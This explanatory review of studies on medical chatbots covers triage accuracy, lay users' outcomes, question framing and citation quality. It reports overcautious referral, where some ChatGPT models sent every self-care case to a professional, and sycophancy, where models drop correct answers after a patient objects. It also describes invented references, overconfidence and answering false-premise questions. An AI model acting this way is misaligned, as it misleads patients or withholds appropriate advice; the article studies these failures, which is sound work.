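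A finding that got less attention but may matter more concerns the banner ChatGPT Health can display linking to a suicide crisis line. For a 27-year-old who had thought about an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 replies when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood results, which have no bearing on whether someone needs a crisis line. Across 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for only four.

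In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argued that the exam-like format had shaped the emergency rate. They tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the reference version of all 60 vignettes, which had no misleading comment and no obstacle to care. They couldn't include ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in Australia. Each model received the original prompt and a version rewritten as a patient might put it, and answered the rewritten version once in free text and once with a single letter. Two of the six, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then converted all the free-text replies into letters.

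The table shows how often each system recommended the emergency department for the four emergency vignettes. The ChatGPT Health column covers all 16 variants of each vignette, while the other columns pool two runs of six models. Where the two LLM judges disagreed, the table gives both counts.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient wording, free text | Six models, patient wording, one letter |
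| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asthma, with test results | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| DKA, with test results | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Under-triage overall | 51.6% | 16.7% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

With the original prompt, the six models missed only the asthma case without test results. When they answered in free text, their under-triage rate rose to half, but the replies were more cautious than that rate suggests. For the diabetic patient with symptoms only, the models typically said that this looked like diabetic ketoacidosis and that the patient should check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if a reading was high or they couldn't test. The judges scored this as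 C, the letter for seeing a doctor within two days, because the scale has no separate letter for same-day care.

Of the 48 free-text replies on these four vignettes, 34 made escalation depend on information the model didn't have. Whether that is safe depends largely on the patient. Someone with a ketone meter who uses it, reads it correctly and acts on the result may get to hospital about as fast as someone told to go at once, but someone who falls asleep before testing won't. A benchmark with one message and one reply can't distinguish these two patients. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a clinician to review a sample of 23 free-text answers, and the clinician rated 20 as safe. This is mildly reassuring, but the sample was small and there was only one reviewer.

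Multiple-choice formats can also lower accuracy. On an asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care, the correct answer, in all 25 free-text replies but in none of 25 when it had to choose a lettered option. GPT-5.2 was correct in all 25 free-text replies and in 4 of 25 multiple-choice ones. The two Claude models were correct every time in both formats.

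The replication doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is accurate, however. Its authors suggest comparing their rates with ChatGPT Health's answers to the same four reference vignettes, of which it missed only one. That comparison makes ChatGPT Health look more accurate than it was, because one of its three successes was the symptoms-only asthma case, and it sent that patient to the emergency department in only one of 16 variants, the reference version. ChatGPT Health also missed DKA in 5 of 16 replies that had the blood results available, an error that none of the six newer or larger models made in any format.

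Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that ChatGPT Health, as it ran in January, repeatedly rated one serious asthma attack as less urgent than it was, sometimes did the same for diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), and displayed its crisis banner unpredictably. Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that the finding that half of emergencies were rated too low does not apply to chatbots in general, and that the scoring format alone can change the figure by 30 percentage points. On all 60 reference vignettes, ChatGPT Health and the six models were about equally accurate, at 80.0% and 81.8% respectively. Part of the remaining disagreement is medical, since the clinician who reviewed the replication's answers did not agree that the asthma patient had to go straight to an emergency department.

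OpenAI responded that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that it keeps updating the model, Pulse reports. The first point has some support. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, found in August that ChatGPT Health asked for more information in 91% of its replies, which the triage prompt had ruled out. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect real use to go worse, because patients describe their symptoms less completely than a vignette does. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a next experiment with scripted answers to the chatbot's follow-up questions, which would test part of this disagreement.

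A larger study of mental-health emergencies also suggests that chatbots in general err towards caution. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, used 112 vignettes with four levels of urgency. The chatbots underrated the urgency of 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). In 763 of their 786 errors, they rated the case too urgent. Here too the models had to pick a letter from a single message, so a forced choice doesn't by itself produce a high miss rate. However, the messages were unusually complete, with a median length of 564 words.

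Weilnhammer and colleagues also had the chatbots rate their own confidence. The chatbots rated it high in 95.6% of replies, including all 23 missed emergencies. A patient who asks a chatbot how sure it is may therefore learn nothing about whether its answer is correct.

### Different answers to the same question

A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a chatbot's answers vary when the same question is repeated. Pu and colleagues tested this with 50 questions that patients had posted on a medical consultation site. They submitted each question three times, in fresh sessions, to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. They did this through both the ChatGPT website and the API, the programming interface that most researchers use because it is much faster than copying and pasting.

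To compare two replies, they listed the diagnoses, tests and other clinical concepts that each had added to the question and calculated the overlap:

overlap = items in both replies / items in either reply

When GPT-5.3 answered the same question repeatedly, on the website or through the API, the concepts in its replies overlapped by about 65% on average, so two replies that each mention seven concepts would share five or six. The cited sources varied far more. Two GPT-5.4 replies to the same question had only 17% to 18% of their web pages in common, or about one shared page if each reply has four or five links. Two people who ask the same question and open the links may therefore be checking largely different evidence.

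The overlap between the website and the API was lower still, at 10.9% for web pages, though the clinical content changed only slightly. The style also differed, but not consistently, as GPT-5.3 asked for more information more often on the website and GPT-5.4 did so more often through the API. These differences complicate nearly every API result above, including NOHARM's main scores and the replication of the triage study. Pu and colleagues want regulators to make developers give researchers access to the consumer product, because some of its behaviour is hard to guess from outside. ChatGPT Health didn't activate for eight of the 50 questions, all of them about someone else's health, so a parent asking about a child may get the ordinary chatbot.

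The way a case is described affects a model's accuracy, as does chance. For each NOHARM case, specialists approved ten changes that should have made no difference to the advice, such as an extra item in the patient's medical history. Every model did worse on the altered versions. Patients often add irrelevant details because knowing what is irrelevant takes training.

### Who marks the answers

Doctors' time is expensive, so most large tests use an LLM to mark the chatbots' replies. NOHARM's automated grader looks trustworthy. Wu and colleagues compared it with three doctors on 1,410 judgements using kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.80 between the grader and the doctors and 0.78 among the doctors themselves.

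DeLucia and colleagues tested LLMs on a harder task, deciding whether a reply to a patient left out anything important. One of their datasets contains 540 replies to questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, with omissions that clinicians had identified. They measured how often an LLM would score a randomly chosen complete reply above a randomly chosen incomplete one, where guessing would give 0.5. The three LLMs (Llama 3.3, OpenBioLLM and GPT-5 Mini) scored between 0.49 and 0.56 on this dataset, and no higher than 0.66 on a set from HealthBench. To catch 90% of the incomplete replies, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the replies, which is no better than choosing replies at random.

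Even when an LLM grader and a clinician both called a reply incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. For one question about exercise in pregnancy, the clinician noted a missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the LLM noted a missing warning about conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Both warnings are sensible, but a checklist written by either grader would have left one out.

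The two sets of results are compatible because the graders had different tasks. NOHARM's grader is given a list of actions to find in the text, while DeLucia's graders mostly had to work out what belonged on the list, which is harder. DeLucia's graders were also weaker than the best models available, and a stronger one might do better. A patient who pastes one chatbot's answer into another and asks what is missing is giving it the harder task. This may still be worth trying with a chatbot from a different company, because Wu and colleagues found that models improved another model's treatment plan by 2.6 percentage points more than they improved their own.

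## What is lost between the patient and the chatbot

In nearly all of those tests, a doctor or researcher chose what to tell the chatbot, and nobody had to act on its reply. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues had lay people write to the chatbot themselves and decide what to do. Their randomised trial at Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, had 1,298 participants from the UK.

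### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, from a cold and hay fever to a blood clot in the lung and bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until all three agreed on which of five levels of care was right: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then listed the conditions each scenario might indicate. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

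Between August and October 2024, the researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web before answering). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants imagined themselves as the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a disposition and named the conditions that had led them to it. Naming one condition from the doctors' list counted as correct. Each group produced 600 answers.

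The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, with the same two questions.

| What the researchers measured | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
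| Model alone picks the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right disposition | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies a success rate of at most about 48% for the control group. The control group was also more likely to name one of the serious conditions that the doctors had flagged. One possible reason is that a page on a health website usually has the name of a condition as its title, while a chatbot may mention the name once in the middle of several paragraphs.

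For dispositions, Bean and colleagues found no significant difference between any chatbot group and the control group. Across all groups, people chose correctly 43% of the time, where random guessing would give 20%, and their mistakes tended to be on the side of too little urgency. The trial could have missed a modest effect, however. With 600 answers in each of two groups, the margin of error on the difference between them is about

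1.96 × √(2 × 0.43 × 0.57 / 600) ≈ 0.056

or 5.6 percentage points either way. A chatbot that improved people's decisions by three or four points would probably have gone undetected, as would one that made them slightly worse.

On their project page, Bean and colleagues tell readers that they are "better off using online searches or our own judgment". The trial supports that advice for naming a condition, but not for deciding where to seek care, because the groups did about equally well at that. Deciding where to seek care usually matters more to a patient. Participants who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes, although it hadn't helped them.

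### Where the right answer disappeared

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in about 69% of conversations with users. This loss of roughly 26 points occurred between the scenario on the participant's screen and the chatbot's reply. A larger loss, of at least 34 points, occurred between the reply and the participant's final answer.

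People may have described their symptoms better than the drop to 69% suggests. The researchers asked the models directly for relevant conditions, and a model can list several when only one has to match. But a user who asks only whether to see a doctor may get good advice that doesn't mention any condition.

The drop after the chatbot's reply is harder to dismiss. On average, the chatbots mentioned 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list, and participants wrote down 1.33, of which 38.7% were on it. Picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions would have been almost as accurate. Correct suggestions helped little. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition more often than the other two models, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions.

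The German trial of Ada found a similar problem, even though the researchers showed participants finished advice instead of having them hold a conversation. Most of those who started with a wrong answer didn't switch when Ada's advice was correct.

### What the transcripts contain

To find out what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out facts the model needed. Only seven of those 16 users added symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones.

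These participants had every relevant fact in writing and could have copied it out, whereas a real patient first has to notice the symptoms and remember when they began. But a real patient also has a stronger reason to be thorough than someone paid £2.25 to take part in a study, so it's hard to say whether real patients leave out more or less.

Several users mainly asked closed questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress. A closed question limits the reply to the cause the user already has in mind. The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, the chatbot began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones as the user gave more detail. In two others, it focused on a single irrelevant term ("pre-eclampsia" in one, "Saudi Arabia" in the other). In one conversation with a British user, a chatbot recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian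 emergency line.

Two participants explained their decisions by talking about the chatbot as if it were a human adviser, and one said the AI had seemed "pretty confident". Another participant held back some symptoms and later used them to test the chatbot's suggestions. In a conversation about kidney stones, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the user guided it to the right conclusion, so lay people can correct a chatbot at least some of the time.

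In the best-known pair of transcripts, from the scenario about bleeding around the brain, two people told GPT-4o about a severe headache, a stiff neck and discomfort in bright light. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) prints their messages. One wrote of "a terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room and over-the-counter painkillers. The other had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* notes that the first piece of advice could kill the patient.

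Only the second person mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, although news reports presented this as opposite advice for the same symptoms. Sudden onset is one of the main signs that separates a bleed from a migraine, so a doctor would also have reacted differently to the two descriptions. But a doctor who heard the first one would have asked how the headache began, and would have worried about meningitis in any case because of the stiff neck. The first patient left out how the headache began, not knowing that it was decisive, and GPT-4o gave advice without asking.

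### Whether exams or simulated patients could have predicted this

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so Bean and colleagues tested two cheaper substitutes. The first was a set of 236 questions from MedQA, a widely used collection of licensing-exam questions, that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios. They compared each model's score on the questions related to a scenario with how well people did on that scenario when using the model, and found that the two were largely unrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

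Noise could partly explain the missing relationship, since the exam score for tinnitus is based on six questions and the one for bleeding around the brain on ten. Still, a developer who relied on these exam results would have learned almost nothing about which scenarios would give users trouble.

The other substitute was a patient played by GPT-4o, which was told to use everyday language, act as if it had no medical knowledge and consult one of the three chatbots before answering the same two questions. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time, well above what people managed. They were also far too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right disposition or all ten chose a wrong one.

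The simulation was too optimistic, and it was also a poor guide to which scenarios people found difficult. For dispositions, the relationship between simulated and real scores was weak. Among GPT-4o's users, people scored about 3.3 points higher on a scenario for every ten points higher that simulated patients scored, and the relationship was weaker still for the other two models. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. Each comparison had only ten scenarios, so the estimates are imprecise, but they give little reason to accept simulated patients in place of real ones.

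### Newer models

The models in the trial date from 2024, so the results may not apply to newer ones. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would score higher on medical benchmarks and call their results a lower bound on performance, but they doubt that the gains would carry over to users.

The trial's results partly support that doubt. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, so better medical knowledge could add only about five percentage points. If a newer chatbot asked good enough questions to name a relevant condition in every conversation, but users still kept it only half the time, as they did in 2024, about 50% of final answers would be correct. The control group did roughly as well without a chatbot. To do much better, a chatbot would also have to present its conclusion so that people recognise and use it. A model that gave one clear recommendation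 instead of several loose possibilities might well manage that, and no trial has ruled it out.

The models themselves had more room to improve on dispositions, which they got right only 56.3% of the time on their own. Progress here has been uneven. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes a test of successive ChatGPT models, without users, that included 13 cases suitable for self-care. Only a few of the models, including o3 and GPT-5, ever recommended self-care, and the others sent every patient to a professional.

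The Oxford team plans to repeat the study in other countries and languages, and over time, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients*. A large Chinese trial could also help. The registry entry for Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* lists 6,360 participants. According to a copy of the entry at Syfrah (2025), participants answered before and after looking for information, as in Levine and Mehrotra's web-search experiment, but they used either DeepSeek or a search engine. Unlike the Oxford trial, this design records what people thought before they had any help.

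The researchers finished collecting data in July 2025 but appear not to have published the results. They didn't register the trial until November 2025, so readers can't tell from the registration whether they chose the outcomes before seeing the data. They also excluded people who finished in under three minutes in the search group and under six in the DeepSeek group. If hasty participants do worse, the stricter limit would make DeepSeek look better than it should, though the limits may differ because a chatbot conversation takes longer than a search.

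*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of PreA, a history-taking chatbot, in real patients who were about to see a specialist. The main outcomes were consultation length, care coordination and ease of communication between patient and doctor. The trial therefore tested whether a chatbot can prepare patients to see a doctor, and doesn't show how people make decisions when they have no doctor to see.

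### The first message

A doctor doesn't expect a patient to arrive with a complete description. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and interviewing the patient matched the final diagnosis. On 28 July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested whether recent models conduct this kind of interview before giving advice. They wrote four cases in which the first message is brief and vague and the danger emerges over later messages, and sent them to three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

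Nine of the 12 opening replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. Many of these also contained questions, and 8 of the 12 replies included at least three relevant to urgency. But important questions were sometimes missing. When the patient with suspected food poisoning reported vomiting, none of the three models' replies included a question about long-term illnesses or regular medicines, so the patient's diabetes and skipped insulin went undetected at that point. When another patient mentioned a sore leg and a possible pulled muscle, all three models suggested treatment for a strain before including any questions about blood clot risk. That patient had one swollen calf after a long journey and was taking hormonal contraception.

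The models gave much more cautious answers to a patient who opened with chest pain. All three began with emergency warning signs and included questions for the patient. So the answers were least cautious when the patient's explanation sounded harmless, which is the kind of explanation a patient who has misjudged the problem is likely to give.

Once patients mentioned the dangerous facts, the models handled them well. All three models recognised possible diabetic ketoacidosis and a possible clot, and they corrected 8 of the 9 risky plans that patients announced, such as going to sleep or massaging the calf. In the ninth case, a man with stomach pain wrote that he was going to drink and sleep, and the OpenAI model misread this as drinking water and approved of small sips.

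Hua and colleagues then added a general instruction to ask the few most useful questions first. The chatbots gave advice before asking questions in 9 of 12 opening replies without the instruction and in none with it, but the questions themselves didn't improve. In further conversations, another LLM played the patient and revealed facts only when asked. Before the script had the patient mention the insulin unprompted, the patient revealed the diabetes in one of three vomiting conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it. With four cases and one run of each, these counts can't show how often chatbots miss such facts in ordinary use, and no human doctors took the same test.

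The order of a reply matters partly because people may not finish reading it. In one example, ChatGPT's reply to the vomiting patient began with possible causes, typical symptoms, tips on fluids and food, and warning signs. Its four questions, including one about major medical conditions, came at the end, and a sick patient could easily stop reading before reaching them.

### Letting the model lead the conversation

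Google's SymptomAI study tested on a much larger scale whether better questions lead to better diagnoses. From June 2025 to April 2026, Breda and colleagues randomly assigned their nearly 14,000 Fitbit users to one of five conversation styles, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash:

- A user-led chat, in which the model had no instruction except to keep to health topics.
- A fixed interview, with the standard questions that medical students learn to ask about when a symptom began, where it is, how bad it is and what makes it better or worse.
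- A flexible version of that interview, in which the model could skip questions that didn't apply.
- A free interview, in which the model chose its own questions and updated its list of possible diagnoses after every message.
- A free interview that gave diagnoses only at the end.

Each of the four interviews produced significantly more accurate diagnoses than the user-led chat. The interviews averaged 75% accuracy, an advantage of about 28%. The user-led chat was right in about 59% of cases if the 28% is a relative gain, or about 47% if it means percentage points. Interviews that used standard medical questions were slightly more accurate than those in which the model chose its own (77.5% and 72.1%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

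This is good evidence that part of the loss in the Oxford trial can be avoided. The same model, with a similar mix of users, reached better diagnoses when it drew the facts out of people instead of waiting for them to volunteer information. The researchers assigned the styles at random, so differences between the users are unlikely to explain the improvement.

The accuracy figures are less reliable because they depend on clinicians' diagnoses as reported by users, and fewer than one in ten users reported one. Users may misremember what they were told, and clinicians are sometimes wrong. People who see a clinician also tend to have different problems from those who wait for a symptom to pass. Some participants reported their diagnosis at the start of the study, so what a doctor had told them may have influenced how they described their symptoms. Accuracy held up reasonably well outside the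 Fitbit population, at 72.6% in a panel of 1,509 people from the general US population.

The study also compared SymptomAI with doctors on 517 of the conversations. Two clinicians read each transcript and wrote their own lists of possible diagnoses, and a third clinician ranked all three lists without knowing who had written them. SymptomAI's list came first more than half the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. The clinicians who wrote lists couldn't examine the patients or ask them questions, so the comparison covers only the last step of a consultation, turning a finished history into a diagnosis. It can't show that people would get a better diagnosis from SymptomAI than from a doctor.

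The researchers also did not measure what users did next. In the Oxford trial, more than half of the total loss came after the chatbot had named a relevant condition, but the researchers scored SymptomAI only on its list of diagnoses. Its users may have ignored a correct diagnosis as often as the Oxford participants did. A model-led interview is a promising protection, but no study at this scale has yet measured what people decide after one.

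### How a question can shape its answer

A patient can also mislead herself by the way she phrases a question. Suppose the woman with aching legs asks, "Can statins cause leg pain?" A chatbot will almost certainly say yes, that muscle pain is a commonly reported side effect, and that she should talk to her doctor before stopping the drug. The reply is accurate, but it leaves her convinced that the statin is causing her pain.

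The reply doesn't justify that conclusion. Bayes' rule in its odds form gives the change that an answer should make to her belief:

odds after the answer = odds before × P(answer | statin is the cause) / P(answer | statin is not the cause)

The chatbot has only her sentence to go on. It would give the same answer whether the statin was hurting her or she had strained her legs in the garden, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds shouldn't move. In the invented trial used earlier, 6% of people on the drug and 5% on the dummy pill have muscle pain. Only one in six of the people who ache on the statin would then ache because of it, so the odds that the statin is causing her pain are 1 to 5 both before and after the answer. If she didn't know that statins can cause muscle pain, the answer has taught her that, but it hasn't helped her tell whether the statin is causing hers.

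She could have asked the same kind of question about a new mattress, a long walk or a lack of vitamin D, and got a qualified yes each time.

An open question would serve her better. She might write that she is 61, that both legs have ached for a week, and that she takes a statin and started an antibiotic ten days ago, then ask what could explain the aches and what other information would help. If the antibiotic is one that raises the level of her statin, the statin is much more likely to be the cause and the problem is more urgent. Her original question would have led her to blame the statin for a poor reason and overlook the antibiotic's effect on it.

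### Questions that rest on a false belief

*MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that, unlike the statin question, contain something untrue. In one example, a frightened person who has found a small bump in an armpit asks for the best treatments for lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. Rather than answer that question, a doctor would explain that lymphoma is rare and that the bump is more likely to be a skin irritation, and would talk about how to find out. The researchers call this redirection.

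They looked for such cases in posts to r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer the public. GPT-5 summarised the question each patient asked and the question the clinician answered, and flagged the pairs that differed for a medical reason. This produced 1,103 cases from 33,090 usable exchanges, or about one in 30. A doctor checked 300 of the flagged cases and found seven that didn't belong. The true share of questions that need redirecting could be somewhat higher, because the team discarded flagged cases that relied on missing context.

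The team then put 100 of the questions to five models. They measured whether each reply corrected at least one false assumption, and whether it still gave the information the patient had requested because of that assumption. For the results in the last column, the researchers gave the model a list of the false assumptions beforehand.

| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Answered the question anyway | Answered anyway, with the false assumptions listed |
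| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% | 39% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72% | 80% | 49% |

The first two columns for GPT-5 add up to 161%, so at least 61 of its 100 replies must count in both. In a typical case, a 67-year-old woman on insulin has a red, injured toe and asks how to remove a splinter. Diabetes makes foot infections dangerous, so she needs someone to look at the toe at once. GPT-5 warned her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red or swollen, and then explained how to remove it.

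Whether such a reply is harmful depends on what the patient takes from it. Sambara and colleagues counted any instructions for removing the splinter as a failure, even when the reply also recommended emergency care. A careful reader might well heed that warning, but it can be easy to miss. Doctors reviewed ten GPT-5 replies that corrected a false assumption, and in three of them the correction made up no more than 5% of the text. The Oxford participants failed to pick out a correct suggestion from an average of about two, so patients seem unlikely to find one sentence of correction in a page of instructions.

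The last column suggests that detecting the mistake is only part of the difficulty. Even when the false assumptions were spelled out, GPT-5 answered the original question 60% of the time. Sambara and colleagues suspect that developers train models to treat helpfulness as answering the question asked. When the models could look up medical texts, all five answered the mistaken question less often, but they also corrected false assumptions less often. GPT-5's rate of correction fell from 88% to 75%.

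The test includes no questions with sound premises, so a model that challenged every patient's assumptions would score well. It also treats the clinician on Reddit as right, although patients know some things about their own bodies that a stranger online does not. A chatbot that doubts patients too readily would cause a different kind of harm from one that accepts their false assumptions.

### When the patient pushes back

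A patient may also state a false belief outright or object to a correct answer. If the model then agrees with the patient instead of giving the correct answer, this is called sycophancy. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, measured how often this happened across 1.2 million trials. They took 500 questions with verified answers from US National Institutes of Health websites and wrote a plausible false claim for each, and a doctor checked the claims. In half of the trials, the claim came with the question. In the rest, the model answered first, and the user then objected with the claim. The analysis of objections covered only trials where the first answer was correct.

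Models accepted the false claim in 2.5% of trials when it came with the question and in 7.0% when the user raised it as an objection. For users presented as lay people, the rates were 2.0% and 5.1%, so the models abandoned about one correct answer in 20 after an objection. The rate after an objection was higher, at 9.0%, for users who said they were doctors. Ping and colleagues did not test patients who report what a doctor supposedly said, although that is probably more common at home.

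After an objection, the five models' rates ranged widely, from 0.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.1% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. All were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the rates may not apply to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. GPT-OSS-120B also judged every trial, including its own, which is a slight concern because it scored best, but its verdicts agreed closely with those of human raters on a sample of 480. The question mattered even more than the model, so a patient could find that the same chatbot holds firm on one subject and gives way on another.

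Researchers don't yet agree on whether an objection is more dangerous than a false claim in the opening message. Ping and colleagues note that SycEval, an earlier test of three closed models, produced the opposite pattern to theirs. Their own two rates also measure slightly different things, because one counts reversals of a correct answer and the other counts wrong answers that match the user's claim.

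These rates are far lower than the 60% to 80% in MedRedFlag, but the two tests measure different failures. A model fails Ping and colleagues' test if it endorses a false statement that the user has made openly. It fails MedRedFlag if it simply answers a question that takes a false belief for granted, and that set includes only questions that a clinician had chosen to redirect. Current models seem fairly good at rejecting a false claim that they are asked to confirm, and much worse at declining to answer on the basis of one. The person who asks for lymphoma treatments never claims to have lymphoma, so the model has no statement to reject.

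Users who objected without offering any evidence changed the model's answer more often (8.7%) than users who cited several invented sources (5.7%). This may be because the models spent more of their written reasoning examining the invented sources when these came after an answer. A patient who replies "I don't think that's right, I'm sure it's the statin" may therefore get an apology and a new answer that reflects only her own message. Asking what would count for and against each explanation avoids giving the chatbot a view to agree with.

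Access to correct information reduced sycophancy but didn't eliminate it. In half of the trials, the researchers put the verified answer in the model's instructions to imitate a chatbot that has retrieved a reliable source. In those trials, the models abandoned the correct answer after an objection 6.3% of the time, compared with 7.8% in the trials without the verified answer.

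## Whether the cited sources support the answer

Ping and colleagues supplied the verified answer themselves. A chatbot that searches the web has to find its own evidence, which the patient sees as links beside the text. Suppose the woman with aching legs reads that muscle pain is no more common on statins than on a dummy pill, with a link to a trial. She could ask four things about that link:

- Does the source exist?
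- Is it reputable?
- Does it support the statement, so that a reader who opened it would find the claim there? This is citation support.
- Does it represent the evidence as a whole, or do most other trials disagree with it?

When a chatbot searches for sources, the ones it cites usually exist, because it can copy the address of a page that the search has just returned. Searching does much less to ensure that a source is reliable, relevant to the claim and consistent with most other research.

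### Invented references

A model without retrieval writes references the way it writes everything else, by predicting one likely token at a time. Surnames and journal titles follow familiar patterns, so a reference can look right even when the paper doesn't exist. *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues, 2023) examined 115 references in 30 short medical papers written by ChatGPT-3.5. Of these references, 54 were invented, 53 cited real papers but contained errors, and only eight were fully correct. The most common error was in the number that identifies a paper in PubMed, the main index of medical research. That number is arbitrary, so a model can't predict it from the rest of the reference.

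Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, later wrote that the problem of invented links "goes away" with retrieval, which is nearly true. *Trust, truth and transparency* (Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy, 2026) tested nine chatbot versions in August 2025 on six common questions about surgery, with and without a request for references, and examined the 1,249 references they gave. Five versions invented none. The others invented about 2% (ChatGPT-5), 10% (DeepSeek R1), 25% (DeepSeek DeepThink) and 34% (Grok 3) of their references, although Grok 3 gave only 29. These four were the only versions that never cited anything unless asked, so they were probably writing some references from memory. Some invented references had made-up web addresses at respected institutions such as the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group.

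Newer tests found even lower rates. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that 1–2% of the cited links were invented. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found 23 untraceable references among roughly 7,700 in July 2026. All 23 came from Claude Sonnet 5.

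However, chatbots don't always search the web, so some answers have no links to check. When Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models, GPT-5.3 searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. In the donated ChatGPT conversations, health questions triggered a search less often than travel questions did. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of 1,140 answers about mental health, 14.5% of ChatGPT's answers had no citations, compared with 0.3% for the AI search engine Perplexity.

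### How reputable the sources are

The quality of the sources depends heavily on the product and its version. Sidhu and colleagues rated each source from 1 to 5. ChatGPT-5's sources averaged 2.4, and it cited Wikipedia 11 times in six replies. Sources from ChatGPT-5 Think, which reasons for longer before it answers, averaged 4.5. Source quality also depends on the underlying search. In the donated conversations, Reddit and YouTube dominated the search results that ChatGPT and Grok received but were absent from Claude's.

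The quality of cited sources has improved, at least for ChatGPT. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, Ekenci and Altan (2026) asked ChatGPT the same 61 questions in December 2024 and August 2026 and requested references after each answer. The share of high-quality sources, such as guidelines, journals and cancer organisations, rose from 77.4% to 96.9%.

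Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that Gemini writes at the top of a search page, cite sources that are slightly less credible than the ordinary search results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google in September 2026 and received an Overview for 96.4% of them. The Overviews cited fewer than half of the top five ordinary results. Their sources came from commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline more often than the ordinary results did, and from hospitals and government agencies less often. The sources also scored lower on four of six measures of credibility, such as whether a page discloses its funding, but the differences were small.

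### How SourceCheckup measures support

Someone has to read a source to find out whether it supports a statement, which takes far longer than checking that it exists. SourceCheckup, a separate project from NOHARM, automates the reading. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, published the results in *Nature Communications*. In the preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), the test had five steps:

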